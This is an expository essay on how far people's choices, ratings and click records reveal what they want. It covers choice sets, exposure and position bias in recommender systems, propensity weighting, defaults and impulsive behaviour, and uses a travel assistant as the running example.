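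Despite the disagreement, people do seem to have a general tendency to take or avoid risks. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, used 39 measures and found a general factor of risk preference, similar to the general factor of intelligence. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used*, which draws on the same data, reports a correlation of 0.85 between people's scores on this factor six months apart. Scores on single behavioural tasks were less stable, although the comparison is a little unfair because a factor based on many measures averages out their random errors. The factor is based on self-ratings and reported habits. Ralph Hertwig, one of the researchers, said in a press release on the science news service idw that the behavioural tasks "don't assess risk preference across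 situations".

Questionnaires also seem to predict a wider range of behaviour than tasks do. Dohmen and colleagues asked people how much of an imaginary €100,000 they would put into an investment that was equally likely to double or halve. The answers predicted who owned shares, but not who smoked or was self-employed, while the 0-to-10 self-rating predicted all three. This lottery was hypothetical, so the result isn't direct evidence against tasks with real payment. The high reliability of self-ratings also doesn't make them valid.

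Behavioural tasks predict choices best when those choices resemble the task. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, past lottery choices predicted new lottery choices slightly better than written instructions did. The weakness of laboratory tasks, which are unfamiliar games played for small sums, is no reason to distrust a phone's record of actual trips. That record also improves with every flight.

### Explaining a choice

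People who know what they like may still not know why they like it. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people have limited access to the causes of their own judgements. According to the summary in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), people explain a choice with a theory of what would plausibly have influenced it. The theory can be right, but it fails when the real influence isn't obvious. In one of Nisbett and Wilson's demonstrations, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the rightmost pair, but nobody gave its position as the reason.

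In experiments on *choice blindness*, Petter Johansson and colleagues (2005) asked people which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, then sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph. Many didn't notice the switch and explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected. The experiments show that people can sincerely invent reasons for a choice, but not that they usually do. Most people also care much less about choosing between two strangers' faces than about choosing a flight or a job.

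*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) provides a more everyday example. In this study, 278 Americans imagined buying four products for a friend. They rated each product after reading its description, and again after each of two further sources, an AI summary of customer reviews and four actual reviews. This let the researchers measure how far each source moved the rating. The participants also ranked the sources by helpfulness.

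In about 67% of cases, people's ranking of the summary and the reviews matched the measured influence of each on their intention to buy. In 28% of cases, people ranked the reviews higher although the summary had influenced them more, and in only 5% did they make the opposite mistake.

The 67% is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it may seem. Participants ranked the reviews above the summary in 84% of cases, and the summary had the larger influence in only about 28%, so anyone who believed that reviews matter more would often have been right. Participants did show some insight beyond that, because the sources they ranked higher for a particular product tended to have influenced them more, with correlations of 0.22 to 0.25 in size. Some of the apparent errors may not be errors, since a shopper can know that a summary influenced her and still consider it unhelpful. The purchases were also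 imaginary, and Wang and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis in advance.

A reason can also be true but incomplete. Chen and colleagues used the public dataset PRISM, in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 answers from 21 AI models on a scale of 1 to 100. Among answers to the same request, those one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher, after controlling for other features and the model that wrote them. People also tended to see longer answers as more factual. Someone who says "I chose it because it was informative" may therefore describe her impression correctly without realising that length helped to create it. An assistant that took her reason at face value and looked for answers dense with facts might miss that she had responded partly to length.

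### Does the question create the preference?

The results may conflict because people often have no ready-made preference to report. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference when asked, so the way they are asked helps determine the answer. Holt and Laury describe an earlier experiment by Steven Kachelmeier and Mohamed Shehata that fits this view. People tended to ask a high price for a lottery they owned but offer a low price for one they didn't, so they appeared to like risk when selling and dislike it when buying.

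Other research suggests that this is a general problem. In *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025) combined 812 estimates from 166 papers and found systematic violations of procedure invariance, the principle that equivalent ways of asking should reveal the same preference. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that even the ranking of people from most to least cautious changes with the method, so an assistant can't fix the problem by applying the same correction to everyone's answers.

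The main reply is that two imprecise measurements of a fixed preference will also disagree, so disagreement alone doesn't show that people construct their preferences when asked. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) develops tests that allow for this noise and applies them to two ways of measuring attitudes to risk: asking people to choose between options, and asking them to put a value on each. The two measures were highly correlated. Even a failed test wouldn't show that preferences are constructed, because the assumptions about noise could be wrong instead. The general factor of risk preference is further evidence against the strongest version of Slovic's view, since people who invented their attitudes from scratch each time would be unlikely to get such similar scores six months apart.

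But noise can't explain why selling prices are consistently higher than buying prices, because random errors would go in both directions. Most plausibly, people have fairly stable broad preferences and work out the details when they need them. The traveller may have disliked rushing all her life without ever having preferred 110 minutes at the airport to 95. If her assistant asks for a number, she'll give one, but it may depend on whether the question mentions queues or early alarms.

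*Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* recommends using more than one method. An assistant could ask the traveller how early she likes to arrive and, some days later, which of two departure times she would pick. If one answer implies arriving 120 minutes before the flight and the other 90, it would be safer to treat her preference as a range than to assume that one answer is correct.

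### The same word for different wants

People can also have a clear preference but express it in a word that means something else to the listener. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote when the PRISM survey asked them to describe in a few sentences how an AI model should behave. By far the most common request was for truthfulness, from 729 people (49%).

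They didn't all mean the same thing by it. Most just asked for facts or accuracy. Of those who said more, some wanted the AI to present all sides and let them form their own opinion, while others wanted reliable sources, preferably "the consensus of groups of experts". A smaller group cared about processes such as peer review or fact-checking. Many asked the AI to admit when it was unsure, and some wanted knowledge even if it was unpopular or politically incorrect.

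People who ask for the same thing in general can want different answers to a particular question. Suppose three users who all asked for truthfulness want to know whether a fashionable diet works. One expects the view of most nutritionists, another also wants to hear from the diet's defenders, and the third would be happiest with "nobody knows yet". An assistant that has recorded only that all three value truthfulness can't tell which answer to give each of them.

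The 49% is approximate, because deciding which values a text expresses takes judgement. Two people independently coded a tenth of the answers and agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.49 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Most of their disagreements seem to have been about vaguer categories, such as helpfulness and friendliness.

Ratings on a scale are ambiguous too. The same survey asked people how important it was to them that an AI be "factual and informative", and the average answer was 89 out of 100. Chen and colleagues compared these ratings with the scores people later gave, and the result depended on how they measured each quality. People who rated a quality as more important gave higher scores to models that other participants considered strong in it. But they did not reliably favour answers that scored higher on a measure computed from the text,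 which for factuality was the density of numbers and names.

Concrete requests were easier to use. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in their later scores, and people who had asked for longer ones gave it more. The software that searched the comments for such requests missed about four in five of them, so the true link may be stronger. If the traveller says she wants a "relaxed" trip, she could mean a long coffee at the gate or an extra half hour in bed, and the assistant could find out which by offering her two departure times.

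## What does a choice show when the rejected options are unknown?

Most records of behaviour leave out the options a person rejected, which makes it hard to infer their preferences from what they chose. When an assistant offers its user two departure times, however, the rejected option is known.

### Available and noticed

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a way to infer preferences from choices alone. His principle was that choosing A reveals a preference for A over B only if B was also available. Someone who orders soup after the fish has sold out hasn't shown that she prefers soup to fish.

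Choosing A shows that a person prefers it to B only if she noticed B. *Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) gives the example of someone who looks only at the first page of search results and picks the best item there. If she would like an item on the second page better, an observer who assumes that she considered all the results will wrongly conclude that she prefers the one she picked.

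Suppose a user books a flight that is $40 cheaper but five hours slower than another on the same route. If the flights are otherwise alike, her travel system may infer that she wouldn't pay $40 to save five hours, so she values her time at less than $8 an hour. That is reasonable if she compared the two. But if she sorted the results by price and booked the first one without seeing the faster flight, the booking doesn't show whether she values an hour at $5 or $50. A system that relied on the $8 figure could keep booking her long layovers to save small sums, and she might not object, because she would never see the alternatives.

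Masatlioglu and colleagues show that choices can sometimes reveal what a person noticed. Their method assumes that removing an option she hadn't noticed leaves her attention unchanged. So if she picks A, but picks something else when B is removed, she must have noticed B. Since she picked A while aware of B, she prefers A to B.

For example, a user who reads only the top two search results sees flights A and B and books A. If B sells out, flight C moves up to second place, and she books C instead. Her switch shows that she had seen B and preferred A to it. If she had still booked A, her choice wouldn't have shown whether she had rejected B or missed it. The test requires two nearly identical choices, one with B and one without, and a travel system will seldom have both.

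### Choices with some noise

Samuelson's principle treats every choice as proof, but people are inconsistent and make mistakes. Researchers therefore often assume that people are merely more likely to choose better options. The usual formula is

$$P(c) = \frac{\exp(\beta u(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta u(c'))}$$

Here $P(c)$ is the probability that the person chooses option $c$. The choice set is $C$, and $c'$ stands for each option in it in turn, including $c$. The utility $u(c)$ is how much the person values $c$. The exponential function, $\exp$, turns every utility into a positive number, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. The parameter $\beta$ describes how reliably the person picks better options. If it is 0, all options are equally likely, and as it grows, the best option becomes almost certain to be chosen.

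To infer a preference, a system calculates how probable the observed choice would be under different utilities. In the example of the two flights, with utility in dollars and $\beta$ set to 0.05, a user who values her time at $20 an hour loses $60 overall by taking the slower flight, because she saves $40 but gives up $100 worth of time. She would book it with a probability of about 5%. A user who values her time at $4 an hour gains $20 and would book it with a probability of about 73%. If the system initially assigned equal probability to these two values, it should assign 94% to $4 an hour after the user books the slower flight.

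If she saw only the slower flight, however, the sum in the formula has a single term, so the probability of her choice is 1 whatever her time is worth to her, and the system should stay at 50%. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) describes a choice driven entirely by the choice set as "silent about preferences". If there is an even chance that she saw the faster flight, regardless of what her time is worth to her, the system should be about 62% sure of the $4. Its confidence depends heavily on which flights she saw, and the booking record doesn't include that.

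Research on real purchases suggests that people often consider only some of their options. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2021) examined which deductible (the part of a claim that they pay themselves) households chose for car collision insurance. More than three in four households made choices that the model could explain only if they had considered a limited set of deductibles. Once the model allowed for this, low levels of risk aversion were enough to explain the data. An assistant that tried to learn a user's attitude to risk from her insurance policy might therefore conclude that she is cautious when she had simply overlooked the higher deductibles.

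Assuming the wrong choice sets can also change which product appears most popular. *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets* (2019) estimated the market share each of several brands would have if everybody considered all of them. In one market, a brand came first with 29% when the choice sets were treated as known, but fourth with 10% when they were treated as unobserved.

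In 1978 the economist Daniel McFadden showed that a sample of the choice set can be enough to estimate preferences. Guevara (2022) explains in *A Note on "A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity"* that if a system uses the chosen option and a random sample of the rejected ones, its estimates will still approach the true values as data accumulate. For a user who considered 300 flights, the system could use the one she booked and 20 others picked at random. Samples drawn in other ways generally need a correction.

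Guevara also examines reconstructing the choice set from past choices. Someone who has taken the 7:10, 7:40 and 8:10 trains to work presumably knows about all three. The method requires many past choices, and it assumes that the person's behaviour, the options she considers and their qualities stay the same. Guevara finds the last assumption plausible for recent supermarket purchases but more debatable for transport, where travel times vary from day to day.

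### Which mistakes about the choice set do harm?

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging stands out. The shopper doesn't notice a cheaper pack on the shelf with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packs will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

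To find out which mistakes do the most harm, Freedman and colleagues ran simulations on four grids containing lava and a goal. A simulated person picked the best route from a limited set. A simulated robot observed the choice, used the noisy-choice formula to infer the person's preferences about lava and extra steps, and planned its own route using those preferences. The robot was sometimes wrong about which routes the person could have chosen. The table shows the average loss, which is how much worse this robot did than one that knew the person's real choice set. A negative loss means the mistake helped. Reaching the goal was worth 2 points.

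| Options the robot assumed | Could the person choose the best option? | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Only some of the person's real options | Yes | 0.04 |
| All the real options and some false ones | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some of the real options and some false ones | Yes | −0.001 |
| All the real options and some false ones | No | 0.228 |
| Some of the real options and some false ones | No | 2.059 |

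Mistakes did little harm on average when the person could choose the best option on either list. Freedman and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the effects of assuming too few options and assuming too many cancel out exactly. Suppose a person would make the same choice from either of two sets. If the robot loses 3 points by mistaking the first set for the second, it gains 3 points by mistaking the second for the first. The average loss is zero if both mistakes are equally likely, which is reassuring for a designer who averages over many such cases, but an individual user can still be left with the 3-point loss.

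The largest losses came when the robot missed some of the person's real options and added false ones, and the best option was among the false ones. The average loss in this case was about as bad as missing the goal altogether, but it came from a few very large losses, the worst of which was 24.7 points. The median loss was zero for all five kinds of mistake.

In one example, a robot inferred the opposite of what a person wanted. The person had only two routes, both long and full of lava, and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot didn't know about the worse route and wrongly believed the person could have taken several shorter, safer ones. The chosen route was therefore the worst on the robot's list, so the robot concluded that the person wanted long routes and plenty of lava.

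The same reversal can happen with the two flights. If a user who values her time highly sees only the slower flight, and the system assumes that she saw both, she appears to have chosen it over the faster one. Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should lean towards assuming a large choice set, because this makes the most harmful kind of mistake less likely. The advice suits their simulations, in which chance decided which options each side had, better than it suits flight searches. A system that assumes its user considered every flight on sale would arrive at the figure of $8 an hour.

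Two of their other suggestions are easier to apply. If somebody chooses an option outside the system's assumed choice set, that set must be wrong, and the system should fall back on some safe behaviour. A system could also check the choice set with the person. For example, a travel assistant could ask, "Did you see the faster flight for $40 more?" It should ask straight away, since people remember rejected options poorly.

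### What the feed displayed

A recommender system has an advantage over a travel assistant because it selects what to show and can record it. Ignoring that record leads to *exposure bias*, the distortion that arises because people can click only on what they are shown.

Suppose a feed shows a man 90 cookery videos and 10 history videos, and he clicks on 72 of the cookery videos and 8 of the history videos. He clicked on 80% of the videos in each category, so he has nine times as many cookery clicks only because the feed showed him nine times as many cookery videos. The click counts alone would make it look as though he likes cookery nine times as much as history. A system trained on those counts might show him even more cookery, which would lead to even more cookery clicks.

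His eight clicks on ten history videos are compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from about 50% to 94%, so he may like history considerably less than cookery, or more. The ten videos are also unlikely to be typical, because recommender systems pick items that they expect the user to like. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2022) point out in *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* that this skews the record towards items that people rate highly, and that a missing click may mean only that the person wasn't aware of the item.

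Even among the items on a screen, people pay more attention to those near the top. This is *position bias*. A simple model of it multiplies two probabilities:

$$P(\text{click}) = P(\text{person looks at that position}) \times P(\text{item is relevant})$$

If everyone looks at the first result but only 40% of people look at the fifth, a fifth result that 20% of people click is relevant to half of those who looked at it. A first result that 30% click gets more clicks but is relevant to only 30% of those who looked at it.

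Researchers can estimate how often people look at each position in search results by comparing clicks on the same page when it appears at different ranks for the same search. Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, did this with data from the Chinese search engine Baidu and found a clear bias towards the top results. Correcting for this bias reliably improved predictions of clicks but did not consistently improve the ranking of results as judged by experts. The corrections may not work well enough outside simulations, or the experts' idea of a relevant page may differ from the users'. Better click predictions therefore don't prove that the estimate of what people want has improved.

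### Weighting by the chance of being shown

In the cookery example, dividing clicks by the number of videos shown was enough. With thousands of items, each with its own chance of appearing, a more general method is to weight each observation by 1 divided by the probability of observing it. Statisticians had long used such weights in surveys, and *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) adapted them for recommender systems.

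Suppose the feed draws on 100 cookery videos and 100 history videos, and that each cookery video has a 90% chance of appearing while each history video has a 10% chance. Each cookery click then counts as 1/0.9, or about 1.1 clicks, and each history click as 1/0.1, or 10. The weighted totals are

$$\frac{72}{0.9} = 80 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{8}{0.1} = 80$$

These are estimates of how many clicks each category would get if the man saw all 200 videos. They are correct on average over many repetitions if the probabilities are right and none is zero. But they have more random error, because one accidental click on a history video raises the estimate for history by ten, while an accidental click on a cookery video adds about one.

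Schnabel and colleagues used a simulation of film ratings to show how misleading unweighted data can be. They compared two sets of predictions. The first wrongly predicted five stars for some one-star films, and the second did so for some four-star films. The true average error was 0.102 stars for the first set and 0.026 for the second. Calculated only from the ratings that the simulated people gave, the errors were 0.011 and 0.173, so the worse set seemed far better. The simulated people, like real ones, seldom rated films they disliked, so most of the serious errors were missing from the data. Weighting the ratings recovered the true figures almost exactly.

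Schnabel and colleagues also tried the method on real ratings of songs and coats. They trained models on ratings of items that people had picked themselves and tested the models on ratings of items picked at random. Weighting cut the mean squared error from 1.89 to 0.99 for songs and from 1.20 to 1.09 for coats.

A newer comparison is less favourable to weighting. *ConAlign* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on the same two datasets and on one from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform. The score was roughly how often a model ranked an item that a user liked above one that the same user didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. On randomly picked items, weighting raised the score from 0.665 to 0.674 for coats, but lowered it from 0.646 to 0.644 for songs and from 0.562 to 0.542 for videos. The results may differ from the earlier ones because the two teams measured different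 things. People mostly rate what they like, so a model trained on their ratings overestimates how much they will like everything. Weighting can correct that without improving the order of the items.

Weighting also requires each item's chance of appearing, which in practice is often a guess. *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) describes a common shortcut, deriving the chance from an item's popularity, and calls setting it properly "a major challenge". According to *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Recommendation with Global Listwise Learning and Progressive Bi-Weighting* (2026), the shortcut systematically underestimates the chances of rarely seen items, because people also find them through friends or by exploring. If the history videos really had a 20% chance of appearing and the system used 10%, every history click would count twice as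 much as it should.

Weighting fails for items that the system never shows. The weight would be 1 divided by 0, which is undefined, and there would be no clicks to apply it to. If the feed has never shown the man a video about chess, reweighting his cookery and history clicks can't reveal whether he likes chess. A system can estimate this from people who resemble him, but that is evidence about other people.

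Items with almost no chance of appearing cause nearly as much trouble. In a test with retail data, *Selection Bias Correction in Retail Intelligence* (2026) found that the largest weight was 681,289 times the smallest, so a few observations could outweigh the rest. It recommends abandoning weighting when the largest weight is more than 100 times the median, and calculating separate averages for groups of similar items instead. A group with little data then gets a poor estimate, but the estimates for other groups aren't affected.

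### Showing things at random

The most direct remedy is to show people some items that the system wouldn't have picked. Kuaishou now does this permanently. According to Zhang and colleagues, each feed the platform builds has a small, fixed chance of including a video drawn at random from all the candidates and inserted at a random position. Every candidate can therefore appear, and neither its popularity nor its place in the feed depends on what the system predicts the user will like.

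Kuaishou trains one model on its huge record of ordinary views and another on its much smaller record of random ones. The second model makes the final recommendations, but during training it learns from the first wherever the first predicts better. In a trial on 10% of traffic, the new system increased daily users by 0.069% and the number of topics in which people showed a sustained interest by 0.097%. These gains are statistically significant but tiny, although Zhang and colleagues note that such figures are hard to move on a mature platform. The figures also measure engagement and retention, which can rise without people getting more of what they want.

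Other companies' systems still learn from uncorrected records. *MELODI* (2026), a ranking model tested on industrial data, learns from purchases among the items that an earlier system displayed. According to its description, it doesn't correct for exposure or position and can perpetuate both biases. *Unbiased Recommender Systems with Implicit Feedback* (2026) reports that estimating the effect of position separately and removing it outperformed earlier corrections on three benchmarks and a large industrial dataset.

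A personal assistant can't copy Kuaishou's approach directly. The platform pools random views from a vast number of people, while an assistant may see its user book only four flights a year, and she wouldn't want any of them booked at random. Showing her an extra option would inconvenience her much less, so the assistant could occasionally add a flight it doesn't expect her to want to its usual three suggestions, and record that she saw all four.

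### An audit of a news app

Even when a system records its recommendations, the record may not show which ones its users saw. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) compared the interests that users of a mobile news app selected, the articles the app recommended and the articles users opened. The data ran from 1 January to 30 June 2026 and included 1,583 user profiles, 95,143 recommended items and 17,512 clicks.

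For 77% of the 698 users with both a profile and usable clicks, the category they clicked on most was among their stated interests. Much of this agreement could be coincidence. When Park shuffled the stated interests among users at random, the figure was still 62%, presumably because many people select and read the same popular categories.

Park also compared each user's stated interests with the three categories the user clicked most. The measure was the number of categories on both lists divided by the number on at least one. A user with three stated interests, one of them among the three most-clicked categories, scores 1/5, or 0.2. The mean was 0.23, compared with 0.16 for shuffled interests. Some of the mismatch comes from sparse data, since the mean was 0.31 among users with at least ten clicks. The app also kept only the current version of each profile, so it is unclear which interests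 a user had selected at the time of a particular click.

The link between recommendations and clicks was weaker still. For 11,440 clicks, the app had a list of articles it had recommended to that user on the same day. Only 11.29% of the clicked articles were on the list. Park calculated that the figure would have been 9.13% if each list were a random draw, of the same length, from all the articles the app had recommended to anybody that day. The difference of 2.16 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 0.64 to 4.37, so the personal lists carried some information about what people would read, but not much. A list of the articles recommended most often to other users that day would have contained 9.52% of the clicked articles.

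Most clicks came from parts of the app other than the recommendation list. Headline sections accounted for 65% of them and category pages for 14%. The rest came from the home feed, the newsroom section, links in other articles and a few minor routes. If an analyst took the recommendation list to be the choice set, about 89% of the choices would fall outside it. By Freedman and colleagues' test, that proves the assumed choice set is wrong.

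The analyst also can't treat an unopened article on the list as a rejected one. The log shows that the app generated the list, but not that the user scrolled down to the article, or even that the recommendation came before the click. The 11.29% is therefore an upper limit on the share of people's reading that those lists could have influenced on the same day, not a measure of how good the recommendations were.

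The audit also shows how easily a sparse record can make someone's interests look narrow, since a person who has clicked five times can't have read about ten subjects. Across all users, the largest category made up 37% of recommendations but 69% of clicks. To allow for the small number of clicks, Park repeatedly drew, for each user, a random sample of recommendations equal in number to the user's clicks. Among the 251 users with the fullest records, the largest category's share was then, on average, only about 7 percentage points higher in clicks than in the sampled recommendations, a far smaller difference than the raw figures suggest.

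These numbers come from one app and may be quite different elsewhere. Knowing what a user saw is a more general problem, because few people find everything they read, buy or book through one list.

### The trains she could have taken

The traveller's phone recorded her arriving at the airport 120, 50, 95, 60 and 105 minutes before her last five flights, an average of 86. It didn't record which trains she could have caught, but her assistant can look up the old timetables. On the trips when she arrived 50 and 60 minutes early, no earlier train was available.

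Those two arrivals are therefore no evidence that she likes to cut it fine. She may have wanted two hours at the airport and had no train that would give her that. Without them, the average is

$$\frac{120 + 95 + 105}{3} \approx 107 \text{ minutes}$$

The assistant should check the timetable for all five trips, not only the two that look too short. If it looked for reasons to exclude a trip only when she arrived late, it would push the average up regardless of her preference. Three trips are also very few. With the earlier standard deviation of 30 minutes, the typical error of their mean is 30/√3, or about 17 minutes, so 107 is compatible with a true average of either 86 or 120.

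The two short trips are still some evidence of what she wanted. If she knew of later trains that would also have got her there in time for the flight, then taking the earliest one suggests that she wanted at least 50 minutes on one occasion and at least 60 on the other. She may also have had the option of a taxi. If she did, and thought of it, she preferred a tight connection to paying the fare, but a timetable can't show whether she thought of it.

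Even the other three arrivals show only roughly how early she wanted to be. If trains ran every half hour, the nearest alternatives to arriving 105 minutes early were 75 and 135, so her ideal could be anywhere from about 90 to 120. Habit, impulse or a false belief about the queues could also have decided which train she took. For future trips, the assistant can at least save the list of trains it showed her along with the one she picked.

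## When do people's choices differ from what they want?

Knowing all the options someone had doesn't settle why they chose one of them. Suppose the assistant knows that the traveller looked at two trains to the airport, one arriving 125 minutes before her flight and the other 95 minutes before, and took the later one. Her choice doesn't establish that she prefers 95 minutes to 125, because she may have expected a short security queue, taken her usual train without thinking, accepted the one her travel app had already selected, or switched off her alarm and gone back to sleep.

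Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, distinguish the preferences that would explain a person's choices from the person's true interests, which are close to considered preferences. Often the two coincide, and they see no reason to second-guess a ten-year-old who picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla. They list five warning signs that a choice may be a poor guide to what somebody wants:

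- The person passively accepted a default.
- The options were complicated.
- The person had little experience of such choices.
- A third party was marketing one of the options.
- The costs and benefits came at different times.

Most of their evidence concerns American retirement savings, where researchers usually know which options the employees had.

### False beliefs

People choose according to what they believe as well as what they want. A cautious American worker may put all her retirement savings into her employer's shares because she wrongly believes they are safe. Her choice would look like an appetite for risk, since she could lose her job and her savings together. But in surveys, workers on average rate their employer's shares as less risky than a diversified fund. Workers can hold such beliefs despite strong evidence against them. When Enron, WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt,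 their employees lost the savings they had invested in company shares, yet workers at other firms did little to reduce their own holdings.

The traveller could make a similar mistake. Suppose the later train gives her an extra half hour at home, which is worth $20 to her, and missing a flight would cost her $500. She believes she has no chance of missing the flight if she takes the earlier train and a 1% chance if she takes the later one. She calculates that this risk costs her $5 on average, so she takes the later train. The real risk is 10%, which costs her $50 on average. If she knew this, she would take the earlier train.

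An assistant that knows the real risk, and assumes she knows it too, will infer that missing a flight costs her less than $200 (20/0.10). It may then book her tight connections. Observing more trips won't correct the error while she is still wrong about the queue, but the assistant could discover it by asking how long she expects the queue to be.

### Defaults left unchanged

People often don't make an active choice and get whatever option someone else set as the default. Beshears and colleagues describe four companies that switched from asking new employees to sign up for a retirement plan to enrolling them automatically, leaving them free to opt out. Six months after joining, 25% to 43% of employees were in the plan under the old rule and 86% to 96% under the new one. The increase ranged from 50 to 67 percentage points across the companies, so the default seems to have decided the outcome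 for at least half of the employees. Some people keep a default because they put off changing it, and others because they take it for a recommendation.

Most defaults have smaller effects. Researchers at Columbia Business School combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants and found that defaults shifted decisions by 0.63 to 0.68 standard deviations on average. A shift of 0.68 would raise the share of people choosing an option from 50% when it isn't the default to about 75% when it is. But *The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021) points out that many studies found no effect or the opposite one, and that the meta-analysis had an $I^2$ of 98%, which means that almost all the variation between results reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. An assistant therefore can't correct for every default by the same amount.

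It can still treat an unchanged default as weak evidence and a changed one as stronger evidence. Suppose a calendar app tells its users when to leave so that they arrive two hours before a flight. Of the people who want two hours, 95% leave the setting alone, and so do 80% of those who would prefer 90 minutes. An assistant that starts with even odds should be only 54% sure that the traveller wants two hours if she has left the setting alone:

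$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.80} \approx 0.54$$

If she has changed the setting, the assistant should be 80% sure that she prefers 90 minutes, because 20% of the users who prefer 90 minutes change it and only 5% of the others do.

Another remedy is to remove the default. One firm told new employees they had to decide within 30 days whether to join its retirement plan, and about 95% did. The enrolment rate was between the rates under the two defaults, slightly closer to the rate under automatic enrolment. This suggests that many employees who don't sign up for a plan would join if they had to decide. An assistant could likewise ask the traveller once how early she wants to arrive, with no answer filled in.

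### Complicated and unfamiliar choices

Complicated choices lead people to put off deciding or to pick whatever is easiest to understand. For every ten extra funds a retirement plan offers, the proportion of employees who join is 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower, and those who join put 3.3 percentage points less of their money into shares. Someone who looked only at the investments might think employees in plans with more funds were more cautious, when the number of funds may explain the difference.

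Two firms offered employees who hadn't joined their savings plan the option to enrol with one preset contribution rate and investment mix. Participation rose by 10 to 22 percentage points, although all the old options were still available and the employees probably hadn't become keener on saving. Similarly, someone who books the first tolerable flight out of 300 may mostly want to stop searching.

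People make mistakes when they are inexperienced and later correct them. New credit card holders pay four times as much in fees as holders with at least four years' experience. After paying a fee, such as one for late payment, a person is a third less likely to pay it again the next month. If people paid late fees because they valued the extra time, there would be no reason for fee payments to fall so sharply. Beshears and colleagues therefore recommend giving more weight to the choices of experienced people.

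That advice works best when mistakes have quick and obvious consequences. A card holder gets a bill within weeks, while a worker who saves too little may not find out for decades. Flying is somewhere in between. If the traveller flies once a month and has a 2% chance of missing each flight, she will miss one every 50 months on average. A long record of tight arrivals may show only that she has been lucky so far.

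Marketing can also lead people to choose things that don't serve them. Index funds that track the same 500 American companies charge fees that differ by a factor of ten, and better customer service doesn't explain the gap. Investors in the expensive funds probably don't prefer high fees. But not every choice influenced by marketing is a mistake. Some people prefer Pepsi in a blind tasting but buy Coke. Beshears and colleagues see no obvious problem with that if these people enjoy drinking from a Coke bottle.

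### Habit and impulse

People who act out of habit repeat an earlier choice without comparing the options again. The traveller may have compared the trains three years ago, when the queues were shorter, and taken the same one ever since. Her twenty trips would then be closer to one choice than to twenty. An assistant that treated them as twenty independent measurements would divide its estimated error by $\sqrt{20}$ and become far too confident.

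Impulsive people may make opposite choices at different times. Beshears and colleagues illustrate this with a standard model in which people give full weight to the present and less to everything later. Suppose the traveller gives the future half weight. Getting up early on Tuesday would cost her 4 units of comfort, and a calm morning at the airport would then be worth 6. On Sunday both lie in the future, so the early start looks worthwhile:

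$$-\tfrac{1}{2} \times 4 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 6 = 1$$

On Tuesday morning the cost is immediate and the benefit is still to come:

$$-4 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 6 = -1$$

Suppose a user sets an alarm on Sunday and switches it off on Tuesday, knowing her options each time she chooses. A system that looks only at her behaviour has contradictory evidence about what she wants, and it can't determine from the record which choice to believe.

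People's actions can also conflict with their plans. At one company, two thirds of survey respondents said they were saving too little. A third of these people planned to increase their contributions within two months, but almost none did.

### More use with less benefit

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) applies a similar idea to feeds. Its model divides a user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. If an item in the feed appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, taking into account what the impulsive self will do once it is open.

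The model has four parameters. While the reflective self is still interested, an item is worth $v$ to it on average. The time the item takes would be worth $W$ if the user spent it on something else. After each item, the reflective self wants another with probability $q$. An item hooks the impulsive self with probability $p$, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness".

A visit has two phases. The first lasts until the reflective self has had enough, which takes $1/(1-q)$ items on average, each with a net benefit of $v - W$. In the second, the impulsive self carries on for another $p/(1-p)$ items on average. These bring no benefit and each costs $W$ in lost time. The average length of a visit, $T$, and its average net benefit, $S$, are therefore

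$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad \text{and} \qquad S = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

If $v$ is 2, $W$ is 1 and $q$ is 0.8, the man who watches cat videos late into the night wants to watch five videos on average. The table shows what happens as the app picks videos that are harder to stop watching.

| Moreishness ($p$) | Videos per visit | Unwanted videos | Net benefit per visit |
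|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, opening the app would leave him worse off, so he stays away. The company would see his viewing climb steadily and then stop. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to users who suddenly delete their accounts after spending a lot of time on a platform.

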